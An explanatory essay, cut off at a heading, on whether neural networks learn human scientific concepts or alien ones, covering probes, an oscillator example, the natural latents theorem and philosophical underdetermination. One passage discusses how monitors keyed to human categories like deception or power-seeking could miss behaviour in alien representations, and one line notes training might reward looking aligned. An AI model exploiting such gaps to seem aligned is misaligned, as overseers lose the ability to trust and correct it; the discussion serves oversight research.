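# Do learned systems converge on human scientific concepts or find alien ones?

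## What it means for a machine to share a scientific concept

A scientific concept is a quantity or category, such as energy, acidity or species, that people use to describe part of the world and predict what it will do. Since the 1970s, computer programs have recovered known scientific laws from tables of measurements and expressed them in terms that a physicist or chemist would recognise. A neural network, by contrast, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Neural networks now predict protein structures and forecast the weather without stating a law. It is an open question whether they make these predictions using the concepts found in textbooks.

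Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable learner to end up with concepts people can recognise, because they think the world itself favours certain concepts. The most developed version of that argument concerns "natural latents", summary quantities that one could recover from any single part of a system. Others reply that the designers of the early programs supplied the right variables in advance, that people notice familiar results more readily than unfamiliar ones, and that an accurate predictor can use quantities no scientist has named. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "sharing a concept" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

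### The working vocabulary

A representation is the pattern of internal numbers by which a trained system encodes an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce words. The activations make up the representation.

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, describe a physicist who watches a particle move at constant speed for a few seconds and compresses the observations into two numbers, the starting position and the speed. The physicist can predict where the particle will be at any later time from those two numbers alone. The paper's network, SciNet, works the same way. An encoder turns the observations into a few numbers, and a decoder takes those numbers and a question and returns an answer. The numbers passed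 between them are latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Speed is a latent variable here because the data contain only times and positions.

The particle's positions at two different moments would describe it just as well as that pair of numbers. Iten and colleagues stress that a good parameterisation is a human choice, not a property of the physical system. For most of their tests, they favoured representations with as few numbers as possible, each statistically independent of the others. This preference is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some explanations to others that fit the same data. Every learner has one, whether it comes from the network's design, the training procedure or an explicit requirement. If the numbers inside such a network match the textbook's, the match may be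 partly due to this preference and not only to the data.

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can cover the same things but divide them differently. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) give the example of Russian speakers, who must choose between a word for lighter blue and one for darker blue, while English speakers can use one word for both.

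Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits data. The program combines variables such as distance and time with operations such as multiplication and powers, tests each candidate against the measurements, and keeps the short ones that fit well. A person can read the resulting formula directly, but normally has to supply the list of variables. A neural network needs less of that help, but nobody can read the regularity it has learned as they would read an equation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that this is because a single concept may spread across many of the network's parameters while a single parameter contributes to many concepts.

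Researchers therefore need tools for finding concepts in a network, and two recur in this literature. A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as a particle's speed, out of a network's representation. The researcher collects many inputs for which the quantity is known and checks whether the probe can recover it from the activations. A sparse autoencoder does not need a target in advance. It breaks a network's activity into many features, few of them active at once. One part turns the activation vector *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, a second part rebuilds *h* from *z*, and training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty, λ‖*z*‖₁, that pushes most entries of *z* to zero. People, or another language model, then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez,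 Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that sparse autoencoders have systematic faults. For instance, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned one may almost never activate.

### One oscillator, three descriptions

Suppose a mass of one is attached to a frictionless spring with a stiffness of one. At one moment, its distance *x* from the resting point is 3 and its velocity *v* is 4.

Those two numbers settle everything the mass will do. So does a second pair. The energy is *E* = (*x*² + *v*²)/2 = (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and the phase φ is an angle that marks how far through its cycle the mass has got, here about 0.64 radians. The formulas *x* = √(2*E*) sin φ and *v* = √(2*E*) cos φ lead back to position and velocity. (At rest the phase has no value, but then there is no motion to predict.)

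A third pair, which no physicist would choose, is *a* = *x* + *v*³ = 3 + 64 = 67 and *b* = *v* = 4. It loses no information, because *x* = *a* − *b*³ recovers the position exactly.

| Description | State now | Law of motion | State a quarter-cycle later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position *x*, velocity *v* | 3, 4 | *x* changes at rate *v*; *v* changes at rate −*x* | 4, −3 |
| Energy *E*, phase φ | 12.5, 0.64 | *E* stays constant; φ grows at rate 1 | 12.5, 2.21 |
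| Scramble *a*, *b* | 67, 4 | *a* changes at rate *b* − 3*b*²(*a* − *b*³); *b* changes at rate *b*³ − *a* | −23, −3 |

The last column describes the same physical state in three ways. For example, the scrambled values convert back through −23 − (−3)³ = 4. A system would make the same predictions with any of the three descriptions, so an observer could not tell from its accuracy which one it used. But energy and phase give the shortest law, since one quantity never changes and the other grows steadily. Position and velocity are the easiest to see and measure. The scramble adds a fifth power to a law that had only first powers, and a person who watched *a* jump from 67 to −23 would have little idea what was happening.

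The example also shows how a probe can mislead. Suppose a network stored the oscillator as *a* and *b*, and a researcher tried to read out position with a linear probe, which can only multiply each internal number by a constant and add the results. Over a full cycle at this energy, the best such probe would account for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in *x*. The low score would suggest that the network does not represent position, even though *a* and *b* determine it exactly. A more flexible probe would recover position, but it could also find quantities the network never uses. For example, a probe that can square and add will recover energy from a network that stores only position and velocity, even if the network never uses energy.

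Real networks show the same variety on a small scale. For *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on pairs of numbers related by *y* = *wx*, where the slope *w* varied from one series to the next. Larger models mostly stored *w* in a form that a linear probe could read. A few stored *w*² instead, and in many of the smaller ones the probes found neither. A model can predict the second *y* without *w*, by multiplying the first *y* by the ratio of the second *x* to the first. When the researchers overwrote the internal numbers to set *w* to 0.5, models that stored the square sometimes behaved as if *w* were 0.5 and sometimes as if it were −0.5, as expected, since squaring loses the sign. The researchers also examined whether transformers model a frictionless oscillator with a recognisable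 method or "alien physics", and concluded that they probably use a standard technique of numerical analysis.

### Convergence, agreement and learnability

Convergence means that separately trained systems arrive at similar representations. Agreement means that those representations match concepts people already have. Learnability means that people could come to understand the representations a system uses, whether or not they are already familiar. Writers on the subject often assume that convergence implies agreement, and that people could not learn representations that don't match their existing concepts.

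The oscillator example shows that they are different. If two networks both store *a* and *b*, they have converged on something no textbook contains, though anyone who knows a little algebra can learn the scrambled pair in a minute. If one network stores position and velocity while another stores energy and phase, their internal numbers differ, yet each agrees with human physics. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that the shape of a representation, its recurrence across models and its translatability into human concepts are separate matters, so "convergence does not imply human interpretability".

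Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. To test convergence, researchers compare one network with another, and they don't need to refer to any human concept. To test agreement, they compare a network with a concept somebody has specified, as a probe does. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the source of the training data. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to contain many human categories. A human concept in a network that has seen only raw trajectories is stronger evidence that the concept comes from the world. Learnability is the hardest of the three to test, because someone has to try to teach the concept to a person.

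Researchers start from different assumptions about what they will find. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many who study the internal mechanisms of networks assume that these mechanisms are algorithms that people can describe at some level. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume instead that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as systems overtake people. They would apply this even to apparent matches such as the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. They would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. On this view, a machine's concept can partly match a human one, and using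 the human name for it hides how close the match is.

### Four possible outcomes

A successful predictor might use the same concept as people do. For the oscillator, this would mean an internal number that rises and falls with energy across many different springs and starting points. Correlation alone would not be enough. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the presence of the concept and to causally affect it. Raising the number should therefore make the network predict wider swings, since an oscillator with more energy swings wider.

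Alternatively, the predictor might represent the same physical content in different coordinates, as the scramble does, and a formula would convert the machine's variables to ours. Whether the system is then human-legible (expressible in concepts that people have or can learn with reasonable effort) depends on the formula's length. People can follow one line of algebra, but a scramble of ten thousand variables might have an exact translation that is too long for anyone to use.

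A third possibility is that a system finds a new concept that people can learn. An alien concept is a quantity or category that a system uses successfully and that matches no existing human concept, but people may still be able to acquire it. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Whether a concept can be learned depends on the learner and the effort involved. Hewitt and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that a learner, even with help, can grasp only what is slightly beyond their present understanding, so a beginner would presumably have learned nothing from the same lessons.

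The last possibility is a concept that people cannot learn. Pierucci and colleagues call such concepts xeno-representations and argue mathematically that they could exist. Any way of sorting a network's possible internal states into two groups defines a property of those states. If there are infinitely many states, there are more ways to sort them than there are finite sentences and formulas, so some properties have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2^*N* ways of sorting them. A list could in principle describe each of these, but it might be far too long to be useful. Most of these groupings are arbitrary, as the paper points out, and no network relies on them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether any trained system uses such a concept.

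Such an experiment is possible up to a point. Researchers can locate a structure, show that it recurs, alter it and measure how the output changes, all without knowing what it means. If every proposed label then failed on new cases, they would have a candidate for a concept that humans cannot understand. They would not have proof, because they could not distinguish it from a concept that nobody has understood yet. They can observe only a move from the fourth outcome to the third, which happens when somebody comes to understand the concept.

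### Why it matters for inspection and for goals

People who oversee AI systems have so far relied heavily on reading what the systems write, including their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that this will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect the models' activations directly. But the usual things to look for in activations, such as deception or the pursuit of power, are human categories. A monitor built from these categories needs a translation if the model represents the same content in different coordinates, and it may miss behaviour that depends on a distinction people lack.

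The difficulty remains when a model translates activations into text automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The explanations proved useful in audits of Anthropic's models, but they sometimes contain plainly false claims. The training objective does not require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to what it encodes, so a text could in principle encode the activations in unfamiliar terms, as *a* and *b* encode position and velocity.

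The same problem arises when someone gives a system a goal in terms of its own concepts. Suppose an engineer wants a controller to keep the oscillator's energy below 13, but mistakes the internal number *a* for position. The engineer's formula would put the present energy at (67² + 4²)/2 = 2,252.5 when it is really 12.5, and the controller would brake hard when no braking was needed. The engineer would soon notice this mistake with a spring. A similar mistake could go unnoticed with a goal such as protecting a patient's health, because the system's nearest equivalent to the human concept might match it in every case anyone had checked but differ in others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in getting an AI to report what it knows, and relates it closely to an older problem called ontology identification.

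## The argument that different minds should find the same abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has argued since 2020 that the world leads every capable learner to the same concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of a complicated system that drops most of the detail but keeps what certain predictions require. If he is right, translating a machine's concepts into human ones would be far easier.

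Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Convergence means that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Each claim could fail while the others held. Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hopes to establish convergence largely by proving theorems.

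### Information that matters far away

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth describes planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The driver's route through the San Francisco area affects the route within Los Angeles only through the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival. Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020) states the idea mathematically. Suppose *X* and *Y* are distant parts of the world that interact only through noisy surroundings. The noise wipes out most of the detail about *X* before it reaches *Y*, so some summary *f*(*X*) predicts *Y* as well as all of *X* does: P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)). On a computer chip, a distant circuit responds only to whether a voltage counts as 0 or 1, not to its exact value.

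A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would predict everything about the trees, yet no component of it would stand for "tree". In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone does not produce the concept. He argues that real systems acquire it because their capacity is limited. They cannot pass a description of every molecule from one step of a calculation to the next, so they need a summary of whatever affects distant things, and "tree" is such a summary. He cites neural networks in which a single neuron or direction of activity tracks trees, although nobody trained them to detect trees.

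Wentworth extended the argument to human values with less confidence. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would contain a simple encoding of human values. He put the chance that AI would turn out aligned this way in the short term at about 10 per cent, partly because training might reward systems for looking aligned.

By 2021 Wentworth had added a physical reason to expect compact summaries. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, the smallest uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can predict where any ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so only they help with long-range prediction. Wentworth planned to build an algorithm, which he called a thermometer for abstractions, that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers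 could then check whether its output matched human concepts.

His *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) shifted the emphasis from distance to repetition. It treats a good abstraction as information that many parts of a system carry. For example, any small patch of a turning gear shows how the whole gear is rotating, whereas the jiggling of one atom appears nowhere else.

### The natural latents theorem

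*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns these ideas into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values. Their latent variables may still be completely different, a possibility that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable he uses.

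The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. A latent satisfies redundancy if either part alone determines its value. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of gas in one container gives almost exactly the same temperature, which is redundancy. Once an observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about the molecules in the other, which is mediation.

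The central result is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable. Because Λ′ is redundant, it can be computed from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. Given any value of Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two computed values are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

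The result also holds approximately, with uncertainty measured as entropy in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share up to ε₁ bits of information once Λ is known, and either part alone leaves up to ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Then Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median result), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε₁ is zero. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first. It is a less reliable guide when the coin is close to fair, and averaged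 over all biases, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. By the theorem, the bias then determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority exactly, one of the two error terms is zero and the bound drops to 0.058. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

However, the two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the majority result carries only one of them. It therefore does not mediate between the batches, so it is not a natural latent.

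If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it because his is a mediator. This guarantees translation. Conversely, suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chooses. Bob could choose *X*₁ itself, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. He could equally choose *X*₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant. Under these assumptions, only a natural latent guarantees translation.

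The argument also applies to some neural networks. Suppose a network takes *X*₁ as input, compresses it into an internal state, and predicts *X*₂ as well as *X*₁ allows. The internal state must be a mediator, because it contains all the information in *X*₁ about *X*₂. If a natural latent exists, the internal state determines it, though the state may also contain much other information.

Two natural latents for the same pair of parts always determine each other, but they can take different forms. For the frictionless oscillator, let *X*₁ be its state now and *X*₂ its state a minute later. Each fixes the other exactly, so the natural latent is the complete state, which can be expressed as position and velocity, as energy and phase, or as the scrambled pair *a* and *b*. If random variations in timing gradually erased the phase without changing the energy, energy would be a natural latent over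 long intervals, and so would energy cubed. The theorem therefore identifies which information two agents must share, but not how they represent it.

### When no exact natural latent exists

Decades earlier, the information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner studied a closely related question. They asked how much information one could extract from each of two variables separately and have the results always agree. Suppose every value of *X*₁ is linked to every value of *X*₂ that can occur with it. If the links fall into separate blocks, either variable alone reveals the block, and the entropy of the block label is the Gács-Körner common information. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) states their main result, that this quantity is zero unless the probabilities have such a block structure. It equals the mutual information (the total information each variable gives about the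 other) only if the variables are independent within each block.

Aaron Wyner defined the common information of two variables as the least information about the pair that any mediator can carry. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives the example of two variables that contain an identical component and are otherwise independent. Their common information is the entropy of that component.

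Most pairs of variables don't divide into separate blocks. For example, two Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, can take any combination of values, so they have no separate blocks and their Gács-Körner quantity is zero. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) shows that, for a correlation of ρ, their mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) and their Wyner's common information is ½ log₂((1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|)). The table compares the three measures, in bits, for a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.5 and for two simpler pairs.

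| Pair of variables | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two records of one fair coin flip, each with its own separate die roll | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

A lemma reported by Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* implies that an exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal. The coin-flip records have such a latent, the result of the flip. The Gaussian pair has none, even though each variable helps to predict the other, because no varying quantity computed from the first variable always matches one computed from the second.

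Exact natural latents are also fragile. Two identical copies of a fair bit have one bit of Gács-Körner common information, but if the copies disagree even once in a billion times, their common information drops to zero. Measurements almost always contain some noise, so any practical use of the theorem depends on its approximate form.

Allowing approximation does not solve the problem for the Gaussian pair. Wang and colleagues relate the gap between Wyner's quantity and the mutual information to failures of redundancy. Any mediator must contain some information about *X*₁ that *X*₂ does not reveal, or the reverse, and the two amounts must add up to at least the gap. Here the gap is about 0.58 bits, so at least one of the variables must leave 0.29 bits or more of uncertainty about the mediator, which exceeds the 0.21 bits the variables share. A constant would be perfectly redundant, but it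 would leave all 0.21 bits unexplained. An approximate natural latent is therefore interesting only when its errors are small compared with the information it is meant to explain.

### From the theorem to the hypothesis

The theorem applies when a natural latent exists. The hypothesis requires that natural latents are widespread and small, that learners use them, and that they match human concepts.

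An earlier result, the telephone theorem, describes what information survives in the limit of an infinitely long chain of variables, each passing information to the next as in the children's game. Wentworth had cited it as evidence that distant parts of a system interact only through small summaries. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) replied that the theorem places no limit on the size of the summary and applies even to chains that pass on everything. The natural latents theorem also places no limit on size. For example, the oscillator's natural latent is as large as the system.

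The critique also identified three wider limitations. One was that the results concerned infinite limits, while useful abstractions operate at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, because it applies to two finite parts and gives explicit error bounds.

The mathematics also does not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions. If Bob's latent determines Alice's, a translation exists, but finding or computing it could be infeasible. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, yet recovering them can take more computation than anyone has. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and accept that agents must still do the hard work of matching words to latents, which is most of the problem for someone inspecting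 a neural network.

The remaining limitation is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob divide the world into the same variables, and whether a latent is natural depends on that division. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, and are otherwise independent. The side is a natural latent, because either particle's position reveals it. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The separation does not reveal the side, so in these variables the side is not a natural latent.

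A defender can answer that physics favours some divisions over others. Influences travel through space from one region to its neighbours, and eyes and cameras receive signals from particular places, so most learners will start with variables that describe separate regions. This is plausible for an animal or a robot, but less clear for a system trained on processed data, such as a table in which somebody has replaced positions with centres of mass.

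Testing whether learners choose the same abstractions in practice requires experiments, and by 2023 there were few. Chan and colleagues quote Wentworth's report that he and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, and that this "basically did not work". A related calculation in an image-generating network had gone well, but he had not written it up. Chan and colleagues suggested a test on images of handwritten digits, though they acknowledged that the calculations might be intractable. Researchers would search for the smallest latent variable that made the pixels independent, and check whether it recorded the digit and the writing style.

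The existing evidence on human-compatibility is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if every grouping of experiences were an equally likely meaning. They also point to recognisable concepts inside neural networks and to similarities between networks, the subject of the "Platonic representation hypothesis". None of this tests whether the concepts are natural latents.

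However, people with nearly identical brains sometimes develop very different concepts. One contributor to the published discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary. Another contributor distinguishes the hypothesis that compact summaries work well (the "useful abstraction hypothesis") from the hypothesis that only one set of them does (the "unique abstraction hypothesis"). The success of science supports the first, but translation between humans and machines would be much easier if the second were true.

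Wentworth replied that minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have the concept of snow will not have slightly different versions of it. This claim is easier to defend but weaker, because minds could draw on a common stock of concepts and a machine could still use many that no person has ever needed.

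### The objection from thermodynamics

Gas temperature is the model case for the wider hypothesis, so doubts about it apply to the hypothesis too. Philosophers of physics have long pointed out that deriving thermodynamics from the laws of molecular motion also requires choosing a level of description and making assumptions about starting conditions. If other choices were equally reasonable, the familiar variables would partly reflect the observer's choices, and a machine might arrive at different ones.

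Thermodynamic entropy is the clearest example. Ludwig Boltzmann defined it by counting the microscopic arrangements compatible with the large-scale state of a gas. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and a physicist must divide the possibilities into cells before counting, a step called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics does not determine the size of the cells. J. Willard Gibbs's fine-grained entropy needs no cells, but it stays constant in an isolated system, so the increase described by the second law appears only after coarse-graining. Even then, the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so explaining why entropy grows towards the future requires a further assumption, usually that the universe began with very low entropy.

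Wentworth and Lorell could reply that their definition does not use entropy in this sense. Temperature meets the definition because separate chunks of gas give the same estimate of it and are otherwise nearly independent. In a classical gas, changing the size of the cells only adds a constant to the entropy, which does not affect temperature because temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that the gas has already reached equilibrium, and a full account of how it got there would require the assumption about the past again.

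The choice of scale is harder to set aside. In a simple gas, a temperature estimate from the kinetic energies of *N* molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3*N*)). For a single molecule the error is 82 per cent, which is too large for the redundancy condition to hold. For a cubic millimetre of air, which contains about 25 million billion molecules, it is about five parts in a billion. Temperature is therefore a natural latent only for chunks above a certain size, and an observer who tracked individual molecules would not find it in any one of them. Observers do not need to agree on an exact chunk size beforehand, however, because those who divide the gas into cubic millimetres will find the same temperature as those who divide it into litres.

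Temperature also poses a difficulty because it has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation, which consists of massless photons, also has a temperature. A defender can reply that a natural latent does not need a single basis. If gas and radiation reach equilibrium in the same oven, a sample of either is enough to find the temperature of both, so temperature is redundant across two very different systems.

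### Concepts that outlast their theories

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latent variables that explain all the interactions between those parts. Any natural latent in the old theory must then be a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist who worked with natural latents could therefore expect them to carry over to a later theory, even one that nobody had yet thought of.

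The theorem assumes that both agents make identical predictions, but philosophers who study how one theory reduces to another have found few cases where the predictions match exactly. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, whereas Newton's theory implies that the acceleration decreases with height, by about 0.03 per cent over the first kilometre, so the two theories strictly contradict each other. Small disagreements may be manageable, because a rule in the appendix to *Natural Latents* implies that if two probability distributions are close, an independence that holds in one holds approximately in the other.

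Concepts can also change meaning. In Newton's physics the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in relativity a helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. Even the claim that general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity took new mathematics to state precisely. General relativity uses one geometric structure to measure both space and time, while Newtonian physics needs two, so physicists first had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometric form.

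A natural latent could survive such changes because it depends on the observations that both theories predict, not on how either theory explains them. The Sun's mass is a plausible example. Astronomers can calculate it (strictly, its product with the gravitational constant) from the orbit of the Earth or of Jupiter, and once they know it, each orbit provides little further information about the other. Einstein's theory has a corresponding quantity in its description of space and time around the Sun, even though it does not treat gravity as a force. If this case is typical, scientific revolutions preserve quantities that can be calculated from many different observations, even though the explanations attached to them may be abandoned.

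Optics suggests a limit to this argument. Sunlight passing through the surface of a swimming pool forms bright curves on the bottom, called caustics. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the curves. Treating light as waves gives a finite brightness and fine fringes, which physicists describe by combining ideas from both theories. If the wavelength is very short, the fringes are too fine to see, and if it is long, the overall pattern blurs away. An observer at either extreme would have no reason to develop the concepts that describe the fringes. The natural latents theorem applies to agents who predict the same observations, so it does not guarantee that a learner whose instruments work at a scale where different regularities dominate will find the same abstractions.

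## The argument that equally good predictors can use different concepts

Many systems have no natural latent, and for those the natural latents theorem does not guarantee that concepts will translate. Philosophers of science have long studied such cases under the name underdetermination, which means that the evidence can fit several theories that describe the world in different terms. Statisticians have since proved a mathematical counterpart about the hidden variables behind a set of data.

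### Theories that fit the same observations

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, argued that even all possible observations might leave the choice of theory open, because different "hypothetical substructures" could have the same observable results. As Bergström explains in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, Quine counted two theories as rivals only if no sentence-by-sentence reinterpretation could turn one into the other. The scrambled oscillator can be reinterpreted this way, so by Quine's standard it is the same theory in another notation.

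Quine took a better candidate from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rulers keep their length. In the other, space is finite, and every object, rulers included, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. If the shrinking follows the right rule, every measurement comes out the same in both theories. Quine once called the two theories logically incompatible, but at about the same time he described them as compatible.

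It is unclear how common such pairs are. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical theories. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, but physicists can drop the claim about drift without changing any predictions. John Earman gives an example that is harder to dismiss, in which Newtonian gravity can be described either as a force or as a curvature of space and time. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin reply that evidence can still favour one of two equivalent theories, for instance because it follows from a more general theory with independent support.

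That reply relies on standards beyond predicting observations, and a neural network does not have to meet them. Bergström doubts that two very different theories could ever be equally good by every scientific standard. He finds it more plausible that a very different theory could have the same observable consequences as ours, even if scientists would consider it worse. If this weaker claim is true, a machine could predict well with unfamiliar concepts.

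### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955, concerns categories rather than whole theories. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A learner that uses "green" and a learner that uses "grue" agree about all of these emeralds, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up in 2050.

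"Grue" looks contrived to people who grew up with "green" and "blue" because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green) would find "green" contrived for the same reason, since they would have to define it as grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many past predictions. A machine with a different history could have different entrenched categories.

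Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data equivalence from empirical equivalence. Theories are data equivalent if they fit the observations already made, and empirically equivalent if they share every observable consequence. Data-equivalent rivals always exist, but Worrall sees no reason to regard them as equally well supported. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, similarly argues that the case for underdetermination depends on an impoverished account of induction.

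These objections are reasonable as a defence of science. The evidence does favour "green", given sensible rules of induction. But such rules require more than fitting past data, and a machine's equivalent is its inductive bias. Two networks with identical test scores are only data equivalent, so they may still make different predictions under new conditions.

### Concepts that change their meaning

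In 1962, the philosophers Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, argued that real theories had differed in this way. They called successive theories incommensurable, meaning that the theories lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of the word "planet", which included the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. Kuhn repeatedly stressed that incommensurable theories can still be compared.

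Feyerabend's main example is more troubling for attempts to read concepts out of a network's numbers. In the medieval impetus theory, a thrown stone keeps moving because an inner force called impetus pushes it along. The proposed measure of impetus was mass times velocity, which is also the formula for momentum. Feyerabend argued that the two concepts are still different, because impetus causes motion while momentum results from it, and in Newton's physics the force on a body moving steadily through empty space is zero. Detecting mass times velocity inside a network with a probe would therefore not show which concept the network had learned, and researchers would also have to examine how the network used that quantity.

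Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that the structure of a good theory survives even when scientists abandon its picture of the world. Worrall gave the best-known example in 1989. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel assumed that light was a vibration in an elastic ether and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's electromagnetic theory leads to the same equations. When light strikes glass with a refractive index of 1.5 head-on, both theories give the reflected share as ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4 per cent.

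This reply holds for relations between measurable quantities, but not for the concepts that people attach to them. It gives some reason to expect that a machine that predicts reflections well will conform to Fresnel's equations, however it represents light. But when physicists adopted Newton's mechanics, they kept the product of mass and velocity and dropped the idea that it measured an inner push.

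A description of structure alone can also contain very little information. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if a theory specifies only a pattern of relations, relations that fit it can be defined on any collection with enough members. A realist must therefore specify which relations matter, which is again a choice of concepts.

### Theories nobody has thought of

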